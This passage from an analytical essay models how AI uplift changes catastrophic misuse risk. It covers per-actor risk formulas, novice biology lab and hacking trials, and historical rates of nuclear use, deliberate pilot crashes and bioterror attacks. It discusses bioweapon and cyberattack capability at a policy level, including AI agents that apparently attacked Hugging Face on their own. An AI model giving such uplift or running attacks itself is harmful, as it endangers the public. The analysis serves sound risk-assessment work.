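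The effect on an estimate of p can be large. Suppose that on 1,000 occasions twenty people could each have taken a risky step, and that somebody took it on 100 of them. If historians learn of 80% of the acts and 2% of the occasions when everyone refrained, they will know of 80 acts and 18 cases of restraint. They would conclude that somebody acts 82% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. Working backwards through the formula, they would estimate p at about 8%, roughly fifteen times its true value of 0.5%.

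The record is also skewed toward acts with striking outcomes. Bostrom and colleagues chose Austin's rabbits because they did obvious damage, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people such as Semmelweis whom later generations admire. Most unilateral acts presumably had modest effects and interest neither side. Adding up such lists can't establish whether acting alone has done more harm or good, because each author picked examples for a purpose and nobody knows how many cases were left out.

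Even a clearly harmful act is an instance of the curse only if other people could have taken the same step and held back because they thought it harmful. Many people could have brought rabbits to Australia before Austin did, but perhaps the idea never occurred to them. If so, their inaction gave him no evidence that bringing rabbits would be harmful.

The box game avoids these problems because it records every player who stayed out and reveals which box was right. A similar record might be possible where unilateral decisions recur. Bostrom and colleagues mention news organisations, which often hold the same sensitive fact, such as the name of a murder suspect whom the police haven't charged. Any one of them can publish it. If editors logged each time they withheld such a fact, and why, a researcher could count the refusals along with the disclosures and see whether p falls as more outlets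 get the story. It might rise instead, since an editor who expects a rival to publish has a commercial reason to go first.

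## Whether access to AI makes an actor capable

Counting the capable actors to get N means treating capability as all or nothing (the threshold assumption). But most serious harms take several steps, and an AI system may help with only some of them. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much using an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task.

### A chain of steps

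The risk per actor, p, is the chance that an actor makes an attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Let a be the chance of an attempt. If success takes k steps, and s_1, s_2 and so on are the chances of completing each step after completing the earlier ones, then

p = a × s_1 × s_2 × ... × s_k.

Suppose a task has five steps and a person has a 50% chance of completing each one. The table shows what happens if AI raises some of those chances to 90%.

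| Steps raised to 90% | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| One | 5.6% |
| Two | 10.1% |
| Three | 18.2% |
| Four | 32.8% |
| All five | 59.0% |

With help on two steps, the person still fails about nine times in ten, because the other three steps each have only a 50% chance of success. Even if AI made those two steps certain to succeed, the overall chance of success could not exceed 12.5%. If one unaided step has only a 1% chance, help with the other steps cannot raise the overall chance above 1%.

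For a large population, the proportional gain matters more. Help with two steps more than triples each person's chance of success. If 10,000 people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of making an attempt, the probability of at least one success in a year is 27% without AI, 64% with help on two steps and 99.7% with help on all five. So AI can greatly raise the danger even if nearly everyone who uses it would fail.

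This model treats capability as a matter of degree, and adds up each actor's chance of trying and succeeding rather than counting capable actors. For example, if a thousand experts each had a 50% chance of success, a million novices each had a 0.1% chance, and all of them tried, the experts would produce 500 successes on average and the novices 1,000. Raising the experts' chance to 75% would add 250 successes, while raising the novices' chance to 0.2% would add 1,000. The novices' improvement would be almost impossible to detect in an experiment, since even 500 novices with a 0.2% chance would produce only one success on average.

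AI that only saves time can also raise the chance of success, because it leaves room for more tries. Someone with a 50% chance per try has an 87.5% chance of completing a step within three tries. With three tries at each step, the chance of completing all five is 51%, which is almost as good as having AI help at every step.

Average success rates can also mislead if the same people do well at every step. Suppose a task has five steps, and half of a group has a 90% chance of completing each one while the other half has a 10% chance. If each step were tested separately, the average score would be 50%, and an analyst who multiplied the five averages would expect 3.1% of the group to complete the task. The actual share would be 29.5%, so the analyst would miss most of the risk.

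### Harms that need several people

If a harm requires several actors to each do their part, its probability is lower than the at-least-one formula gives, but it rises more steeply with p. The table shows this for 100 independent actors.

| Risk per actor | At least one acts | At least two act | At least three act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39.4% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 63.4% | 26.4% | 7.9% |
| 2% | 86.7% | 59.7% | 32.3% |

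Doubling the risk per actor from 1% to 2% raises the chance of at least one act by about a third, but quadruples the chance of at least three. A modest uplift could therefore greatly increase the risk of a disaster that takes several separate attacks, such as a wave that overwhelms a country's hospitals.

These figures fit a conspiracy less well, because its members have to find and trust one another. A conspiracy of three is therefore less likely than the existence of three willing strangers, though a determined leader might also recruit people who would never have acted alone. AI could reduce the number of people a plot needs. If an AI system supplied the skills of two missing accomplices, the probability that enough willing people exist would rise from 7.9% to 63.4% at a 1% risk per actor, even if nobody had become more willing to act.

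### Harm of different sizes

A single probability also doesn't show how bad the harm is. An attack may fall short of its aim and still kill people, so "success" at the last step is often a matter of degree. Suppose there is one successful attack a year on average, and each has a 90% chance of killing ten people, a 9.9% chance of killing a thousand and a 0.1% chance of killing a million. Now compare two ways AI could make things worse.

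| Situation | At least one attack | At least one that kills 1,000 or more | At least one that kills a million | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 1,108 |
| Twice as many attacks | 86% | 18% | 0.2% | 2,216 |
| Same number, but the worst kind is three times as likely | 63% | 9.5% | 0.3% | 3,106 |

The last row has the most expected deaths, yet the chance of at least one attack is the same as at the start. An analyst therefore needs a distribution of losses, which gives the chance of exceeding each level of harm. This matters for AI because helping many novices mainly produces more attacks, while helping a few experts might produce worse ones.

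### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on uplift in physical work comes from a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters removed. The other 76 could use only the internet. The tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The participants received no technical instruction, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

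Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference.

The detailed results were somewhat more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), where they also succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they added later, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely.

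If a 1.4-fold gain applied at each of three steps in a simple chain, the overall gain would be about 2.7-fold. The same pooled model estimates a 1.3-fold gain for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. There is too little data to tell whether small gains compound. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

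The results for these novices and models don't support Hendrycks and colleagues' argument that AI could give dangerous skills to orders of magnitude more people. But the control group's results also cast some doubt on the threshold assumption. About one novice in fifteen completed the core tasks using only the internet, so a count of trained experts leaves out people whose chance of success is well above zero.

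The results surprised most of the people who had tried to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey of 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records. The median prediction was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate predictions, at 30% without AI and 40% with it.

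Parry and colleagues also asked how a different result would affect the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. If a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median forecast would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, a little more than double. In the chain model, a fivefold gain at one stage multiplies a novice's whole risk by five, however hard the other stages are. The smaller rise makes sense if novices account for only about a third of the outbreak risk, with the rest coming from laboratory accidents and people who already have the skills. (That third is only what the medians imply, and forecasts of such rare events are rough.)

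### Bad advice or clumsy hands

One explanation for the weak result is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain from laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. Another explanation is that the AI models gave bad advice. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, said the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because better models could quickly fix the advice without giving people the practical skills they lack.

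Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. In one task, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, but only 12 finished. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used an approach in their final attempt that could have worked. Laboratory skill had looked like the main obstacle because the original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials.

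About 48% of the people who began had a workable plan, and 41% of those carried it out, so 20% finished overall. If better advice had given 90% a workable plan, and 41% of those had still carried it out, 37% would have finished. That estimate may be too high, because the people with bad plans might also have been worse in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to what the same novices could do now.

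### Novices at a computer

AI helped novices far more when the work was entirely digital. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half.

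On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 27.7% and novices without it scored 5.1%. Expert virologists, who could use the internet but not AI, scored 22.2%. These scores don't establish that the novices could do a virologist's work. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tests, and the experts had at most 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Test takers are also given a clear description of the problem, whereas someone in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong.

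AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the key research paper. If so, part of AI's benefit on other tasks came from helping novices find the right source, and it would help less if they already had that source. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the AI models also affected the virology task.

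Anthropic's own tests, described in the Brazilian news report *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (Último Segundo, 2026), show a similar difference between laboratory work and planning. A 2024 experiment with basic laboratory procedures found no evidence that Claude helped. In a later test, people had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those who had only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

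### What stands between a good answer and an attack

Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long pathway. She sees technical, operational and motivational barriers along the whole route. An attacker would still need materials, a working agent and a means of using it. In the chain model, these steps keep their old values when AI improves the others.

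Researchers disagree about how high the remaining barriers are, even within RAND. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on inexperience for security, because they think the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some support for both sides, since most novices failed, but more than half of those without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult.

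The laboratory trial could overstate or understate how well a real attacker would do. Hong and colleagues made the work easier than a real attempt by supplying the laboratory and materials, splitting the work into separate tasks, and not requiring anyone to hide what they were doing. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, adds that the harmless virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. But participants had only 156 hours, whereas an attacker might spend years. Participants also could not ask another person for help, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine.

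Luca Righetti, another of the trial's senior researchers, writes in a post for METR (2026) that the trial directly tested only one danger, that AI could help novices do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Experts matter at least as much. AI may help them more because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers, and they have fewer weak steps to hold them back. Prior biology experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped with growing cells, but everybody in the trial was close to a beginner. Testing experts is harder because they are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for a new design.

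None of these studies measures a, the chance that someone makes an attempt, because the participants were volunteers with no wish to hurt anyone. How often people with the means try to cause mass harm has to be estimated from historical records. Uplift could still affect the number of attempts, since people may be more willing to start something they expect to finish. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were more confident throughout, and that even those who felt completely certain were right only about 45% of the time. If AI made attackers overconfident in the same way, it could increase attempts more than successes. Some of the extra failed attempts would expose the attackers, but others could still hurt someone.

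### Evidence on newer models

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026. Hindustan Times reported in May that Active Site planned a follow-up for later in the year. A trial on this scale is slow compared with AI development. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it ran. Righetti proposes running such trials every six months and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each model.

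The evidence on newer models comes mostly from those cheaper tests. Anthropic found that experts with doctorates who used its Mythos and Opus models worked faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments than experts with only the internet. But every plan contained at least one error that would make it fail in practice, and the models tended to encourage unworkable ideas. This limits what a user who can't spot the mistakes could do with the models, but it is less reassuring about someone who can test a plan, find the fault and try again.

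*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents without human users on 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The agents chose what to do next, and graders compared their answers with what the laboratory had decided. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to draw out the knowledge they needed, so a user who knows what to ask might get much more from them than a novice. Each agent attempted each task only once, and a laboratory's actual decision isn't always the only good one.

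### When AI carries out the steps itself

Hacking involves few of the physical obstacles that slow a biological attack. An AI agent can carry out the steps itself, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so a person's involvement in digital work can lower the chance of success.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that the length of hacking tasks AI agents can complete by themselves has been doubling every few months. These tests require no minimum level of skill from the user, because the agent does the work. The institute also commissioned a randomised trial of AI as an assistant to people. In the trial, described in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 participants at different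 skill levels, half of them with AI, attempted a range of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial measures something different from the agent tests, because how much an assistant helps depends on who is using it.

Software also makes attempts easy to repeat. If an agent has a 3.1% chance of completing a five-step attack, a hundred independent runs have a 96% chance of at least one success. A person in a laboratory might need weeks for each try. The chance of success would be lower than 96% if the runs shared flaws or a defender noticed the early failures.

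The threshold assumption may therefore fit hacking better than biology. If the agent does everything, a beginner and an expert with the same model have about the same chance of success, and the number of capable actors is close to the number of people who can get such a model and run it without restrictions. But when the owner of a widely used program fixes the flaw that the agent exploits, all of these actors lose that route at once.

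Success in a test doesn't always lead to harm in the real world. A simulated network that nobody is monitoring is an easier target than a real one, and defenders can use the same AI systems to find flaws before attackers do. The harm from successful attacks also varies widely. A company with good backups may recover in a day, while an attack that shuts down a hospital could kill people.

Laboratory automation could make biology more like software, if machines took over the physical steps that novices find hard. Developers have begun to test for this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test, using harmless organisms, of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. A simulation can test an AI system's decisions, but it leaves out much of what makes laboratory work fail, such as contaminated samples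 and equipment that doesn't behave as expected.

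## What past records show about the risk per actor

Historical records could show that thousands of capable actors are safe only if they established that the risk per actor is extremely small.

### How small the risk has to be

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2018) calculates how long a civilization can expect to last if many people, groups or states can each end it. If there are N capable actors and each poses a yearly risk p (E and P in the paper), the chance of surviving y years is (1 − p)^(Ny). This chance falls to one half after about 0.693/(Np) years, the median survival time.

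| Capable actors | Median survival if p is one in a million | Yearly p that keeps the risk over a century at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69,300 years | one in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 693 years | one in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 69 years | one in 100 million |
| 1,000,000 | 8 months | one in 10 billion |

The median can make the risk seem smaller than it is. With 10,000 actors and a p of one in ten million, the median is 693 years, but the risk reaches 1% in about ten years. The calculation also holds N fixed. If N grew by 2% a year, the median would fall to about 135 years.

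To estimate how large N could become, Sotos searched the medical database PubMed for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found 1,555,661 different author names, about 180,000 of which appeared on five or more articles. He uses these counts as a rough guide to how many people could exploit some future technique for ending civilization, though he accepts that far fewer were engineering organisms at the time. He put the actual N at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia, because he includes only actors who can both obtain and deliver the weapon. The 180,000 figure is six times the estimate of 30,000 that Hendrycks and colleagues cite. Being named on five papers is also weak evidence of laboratory skill, since statisticians and hospital doctors are listed as authors on such papers too.

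Sotos (2021) calculates in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* that if 3,000 molecular biologists could end civilization, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a year, civilization's median survival time would be 231 years. With 180,000 it would be under four years. He also extends the model to unequal actors. An actor with k times the standard risk counts as k actors, provided that nobody's yearly risk exceeds about 10%, above which the exact formula is needed. In one example, money is the obstacle, so only the 2,755 people and families who had at least a billion dollars in 2021 are capable. If each has a yearly risk of one in a million, the median is 251 years. If one of them has a yearly risk of 15% instead, the median is 4.2 years.

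Sotos uses this rule to argue that a superintelligence would matter little in a world where many people could already end civilization. Adding one actor of ordinary risk to 3,000 biologists shortens the median by 28 days. But he also considers a superintelligence with a 5% yearly risk, which equals the combined risk from 50,000 biologists. By his formula, adding it to the 3,000 would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. He replies that a world with 50,000 such people is nearer and more likely than software that wants to kill everyone. His formula can't support that reply, which is a forecast about N and p.

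Uncertainty about a value of p that all the actors share lengthens survival, contrary to Sotos's claim that a spread of values around the same average always shortens it. With ten thousand actors and a known p of one in a million, the median survival time is 69 years. If p is instead equally likely to be zero for all of them or two in a million for all of them, the chance of survival never falls below one half.

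### People who would act at any cost

Sotos's P covers every reason an actor might cause the disaster, including greed, hatred, mental illness and incompetence. Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" is narrower, because it includes only actors who would act even if they would suffer greatly for it.

The danger depends on how many members of this residual also have the means to cause mass destruction. Bostrom describes an easy path to mass destruction as fatal when that number is large enough. In a hypothetical case where one person in a million belongs to the residual, the world contains about 8,000 of them. If 30,000 people can make a pandemic virus, and skill is unrelated to willingness, the expected number who are both able and willing is 0.03, which gives a 3% chance that at least one exists. If three million people can make one, the expected number is three, and the chance rises to 95%.

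The residual could grow over time. Bostrom expects a destructive act to attract more people once somebody has done it, because everyone then knows it is possible. An estimate of p from before the first attack could therefore be too low for the period after it.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear use in war

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa once had them. Together, these states have held them for about 500 state-years since 1945, depending on when one dates the Israeli and Indian arsenals. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki.

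Suppose each state-year carried the same independent risk p. The chance of 500 peaceful state-years is then (1 − p)^500, which is about 5% when p is 0.6% and lower when p is higher. Statisticians therefore call 0.6% the 95% upper bound on p. In general, after n trials without an event, the bound is about 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05.

If nine states each carried a yearly risk of 0.6%, the chance of at least one use would be about 5% per year and 99.6% over a century. The same record is also consistent with zero risk.

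Even after 81 years of evidence, a best estimate of p, as opposed to an upper bound, depends heavily on which values of p seemed plausible before anyone looked at the record. If every value from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely, the 500 state-years bring the average p down to 0.2%, and the chance that at least one of nine states uses a nuclear weapon in the next century is 64%. With the Jeffreys prior, another common starting point that gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, that chance is 40%.

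States are not independent either. If in any year either all of them used nuclear weapons or none did, the record would contain 81 separate trials instead of 500, and the bound on each state's yearly risk would rise from 0.6% to 3.6%. The bound on the world's yearly risk would also be 3.6%, slightly below the 5% for nine independent states. With this kind of dependence, we can therefore infer much less about each state's risk, but no less about the world's.

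Years also resemble one another, because the same governments, alliances and military plans persist from one to the next. Most of the danger may come in a few crises, such as the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. If there have been ten such crises, surviving all ten is compatible with a chance of nuclear use as high as 26% in each. A future with more frequent crises would then be more dangerous than the number of years without nuclear use suggests.

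Nuclear states are also subject to deterrence, so their record can't be carried over to individuals. Even a perfect record among individuals would take far too long to be reassuring, because showing with 95% confidence that p is below one in 100 million requires about 300 million actor-years without an event, or 30,000 years for ten thousand actors. And if the event is the end of civilization, anyone able to check the record will find that it hasn't happened, whatever p was, so its absence is arguably weaker evidence than the absence of smaller events.

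### Pilots who crashed on purpose

Airline pilots are a better test of what individuals do with the power to kill many people. A pilot can destroy an aircraft within minutes, without special preparation, so the rate of deliberate crashes depends mainly on how many pilots are willing to cause one and whether anyone else on board can stop them.

From 1996 to 2025, investigators attributed two crashes of passenger flights to a pilot's deliberate act, and no government seriously disputed the findings. In 2013, the captain of a Mozambican airliner flew it into the ground in Namibia, killing 33 people. In 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight did the same in the French Alps, killing 150. American investigators also blamed pilots for the crashes of a SilkAir flight in 1997 and an EgyptAir flight in 1999, but Indonesian investigators could not determine the cause of the SilkAir crash, and Egypt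 rejected the American account of the EgyptAir crash. Some people also suspect a deliberate act in the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight 370 in 2014 and the crash of a China Eastern flight in 2022.

The world's airlines now employ several hundred thousand pilots. If the average over those thirty years was 200,000, which is a guess, the record covers six million pilot-years. Two crashes give a yearly rate of one in 3 million per pilot, and six would give one in a million. With only two crashes, chance alone makes the first estimate very uncertain, with a 95% range from about one in 25 million to one in 830,000.

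If 10,000 people were able to end civilization, and each had a one in 3 million chance of doing so each year, there would be a 28% chance that one of them did so within a century. That rate is more than thirty times too high to keep the risk at 1%, which would require one in 100 million. With 180,000 such people at the one in 3 million rate, civilization's median survival time would be about twelve years.

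But pilots may not be a good guide to people who could build a weapon. A suicidal pilot can act on an impulse, and the passengers' deaths may be incidental to his own. Making a pandemic virus would take months of work and a lasting wish to kill strangers, so p should be lower than it is for pilots.

On the other hand, airlines check their pilots' health and usually seat two of them together, so the rate for people without such supervision could be higher. In 2023, the crew of an American regional flight stopped an off-duty pilot who was trying to shut down the engines. The Germanwings co-pilot got around this protection by locking the captain out of the cockpit, behind a door that airlines had strengthened against hijackers after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

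### Biological and chemical attacks

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult, had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. Peter Bergen, a writer on terrorism, reviews this attack and later ones in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point. He concludes that even groups with scientific knowledge and plenty of money have managed only small chemical or biological attacks.

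Aum had also tried biological weapons. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but they used a strain meant for vaccinating animals, and nobody is known to have died. Although the cult had the will, money and staff for an attack, choosing the wrong strain was enough to make it fail.

The Islamic State had even more resources, with some 30,000 fighters at one point and the ability to tax a population larger than New York City's, but the mustard gas it made between 2015 and 2017 was weak by First World War standards. Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. The CIA officer who led the operations against the bombers said the deaths were caused by the explosions rather than the chlorine. Bergen describes three would-be poisoners, in Britain, Germany and India, who tried to make ricin from castor beans, and none of them got as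 far as using it.

The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, are different because the FBI traced them to an expert. It concluded that Bruce Ivins, who studied biological weapons for the American government and had access to secure laboratories, had sent them alone. He died before prosecutors could bring the case to trial.

This case allows a crude estimate. Suppose an average of 10,000 people had similar skill and access over fifty years (again a guess). One attack in those 500,000 person-years is a rate of one in 500,000 per person per year.

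| Record | Events | Actor-years | Yearly rate per actor | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear states | 0 | about 500 | unknown | at most one in 167 |
| Airline pilots | 2 | about 6 million | one in 3 million | one in 25 million to one in 830,000 |
| Scientists with dangerous agents | 1 | about 500,000 | one in 500,000 | one in 20 million to one in 90,000 |

Even the lowest figures for pilots and scientists are several times the one in 100 million that 10,000 actors would need. But the ranges allow only for chance, not for errors in the guessed numbers of people. These past events were also much smaller than the disaster in question. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, and someone willing to post it to a few offices may be unwilling to start a pandemic. No record shows how much rarer it is to be willing to start a pandemic.

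### Why there have been so few attempts

*Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) argues that lack of capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motivation has, since anyone can want to cause mass harm but planning and carrying it out takes knowledge. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, similarly said that many terrorists "would dearly love" a chemical, biological or radiological weapon but have not found one easy to get (LBC, *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*). Bostrom thinks that both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda would probably have used nuclear or biological weapons if they had obtained them.

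Terrorists may also prefer other methods. According to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, failure can expose a group's network, deprive the group of its refuge and alienate its supporters, so groups tend to choose methods that work, such as guns, bombs and vehicles. Bergen compares Ivins, the leading anthrax expert, with Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group. Mateen shot and killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as Ivins killed. According to RUSI's *25 Years After 9/11. The Next Global Shock Could be Infinitely Worse*, a chemical or biological attack is extremely hard to carry out, whereas an isolated young man can attack with a kitchen knife or the family car.

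These explanations can produce the same record but lead to very different forecasts. Suppose that one actor in a million attacks each year. That could be because one in 10,000 wants to and 1% of those are able, or because one in a million wants to and all of them are able. If AI made everybody able, attacks would become a hundred times as common in the first case and no more common in the second. If terrorists want mass casualties but prefer guns, the effect would depend on whether AI made biological weapons more reliable than guns, which is harder than making them possible.

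All pilots already have the means to crash a plane, so their low rate suggests that very few people with the means want to kill a planeload of strangers. This fits the second case better than the first. But people don't usually become pilots in order to crash, while someone might learn to make a virus because he wants to use it. Sotos points out that a single person who acquires the skill for that purpose has a p close to 1.

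### Whether skill and willingness go together

The main reason to expect skilled people to be less dangerous is that skill in biology takes years to acquire. During those years, students have to work steadily, get along with supervisors and pass through institutions that may notice disturbing behaviour. By the end, most have a career and friends to lose. If this process filters out people who want to kill, an estimate of p based on past experts will be too low for the people whom AI might make capable.

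An example with invented numbers can show how much the filter matters. It starts with 30,000 experts, and AI adds three million newcomers, of whom one in a million would carry out an attack.

| Share of experts who would attack | Expected attackers among the experts | Expected attackers after AI adds the newcomers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million | 0.003 | 3.0 | 1,000 times |
| One in a million | 0.03 | 3.0 | 100 times |
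| One in 100,000 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 11 times |

The number of capable people grows about a hundredfold in every row. Danger grows much faster than that if experts are unusually peaceful, and more slowly if they are unusually dangerous. The final danger is nearly the same in each case because the newcomers account for most of it. The rows differ in how wrong a forecaster would be to apply the experts' rate to everyone. In the top row, that forecaster would expect 0.3 attackers instead of three.

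The evidence that skilled people are less willing to do harm is weaker than the argument suggests. Bergen and a colleague examined 79 people responsible for five major jihadi attacks between 1993 and 2005. All the masterminds had university degrees. More than half of the group had attended university, and most of those had studied a scientific or technical subject. In a later book on extremists of several ideologies, the social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had attended university.

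If engineers make up a larger share of terrorists with degrees than of graduates in general, this suggests that engineers are more likely than other graduates to become terrorists. For example, if engineers made up 10% of graduates but 40% of terrorists with degrees, an engineer would be six times as likely as another graduate to be a terrorist. Skill and willingness would then be positively related.

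But the 79 attackers in Bergen's sample all took part in attacks that worked. If competent people are more likely to succeed, a sample of successful attackers will contain many competent people even if willingness is unrelated to skill. Groups also recruit engineers because they need them. And an engineering degree doesn't give someone experience with viruses, so we can't conclude from these figures that virologists are as willing as engineers.

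Mass shootings give a rough check on the risk from people not selected by a profession. Tens of millions of Americans own guns, and since 2010 roughly one shooting a year has killed ten or more people. The yearly rate per owner is therefore one in tens of millions, which is lower than the rate for pilots, even though pilots go through long training and medical checks. A gunman needs to plan more and faces the police, so the comparison doesn't show that pilots are a dangerous group. It does count against assuming that untrained people must have a higher p than trained people.

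### The case that AI breaks the link

If training filters out dangerous people, it may do so partly by taking a long time. Suppose a murderous intention fades at a constant rate and lasts a year on average. Only 0.7% of people who form one would still have it after five years of study. If AI cut the preparation to three months, 78% would still have it, more than a hundred times as many. Friends, teachers and police would also have less time to notice the intention. This mechanism doesn't require anyone's character to change, and it fits Amodei's worry about the "disturbed loner".

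There is also evidence that violent groups readily adopt AI. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) describes her interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They had used leading AI systems since 2023 to operate captured weapons, make bombs more lethal and study failed attacks. One former commander, who valued AI for its accuracy, told her, "Trial and error can kill you." If AI reduces the chance of failure, it weakens one of the main reasons that groups have kept to familiar weapons.

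### The case that it does not

Boko Haram used AI to get better at what it already did. Juelich doesn't claim that any of these uses came close to a catastrophe, and the members were clearly willing fighters. The interviews are good evidence that willing people will use AI, but they don't measure whether AI gives willing novices the ability to cause mass death.

The individual cases are similar. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that American police called the January 2025 explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. The bomber was a serving special forces soldier, so he already had far more relevant training than most people. He was the only person who died.

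Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) distinguish what a tool lets people do in the physical world from what it lets them do with information. Chatbots mainly help with information. If making a virus still takes months of patient physical work, that work will still filter out impulsive people, even when AI has removed the need for a degree. The need for secrecy will also remain an obstacle, because someone who buys equipment and works in a rented laboratory for half a year can still attract attention.

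A sceptic can also accept the figures on terrorists' education and conclude that skilled people were never much less willing to attack. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and Ivins was an expert, yet their attacks killed 13 and five people respectively. On this view, the hard part was turning skill into a working weapon. That is reassuring about novices, but less so about groups like Aum, which had the wrong strain of anthrax. An AI system that could have told its members so would have been most useful to people who already had everything else.

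The record since AI assistants became common is too short to show how large the risk per actor is. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), defines a major AI-enabled terror event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. No such event appears to have happened yet. By the 3/n rule, three years without one are compatible with a true rate of up to one a year. Models were also much weaker at the start of those three years than they are now, and the current ones have been in use for only a few months.

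## How many actors hold dangerous AI capabilities

The capable actors, N, are easier to count for nuclear weapons than for AI, because nuclear materials are hard to make and to hide. A trained AI model is a set of files, which its developer can keep private, rent out or publish for anyone to copy. Depending on that choice, the same model can give a dangerous capability to one company or to thousands of people. The count also depends on the harm in question.

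### Which actors to count

Only a few companies can train a leading model. They are the actors to count if the harm comes from building a new system, for example if a developer loses control of it.

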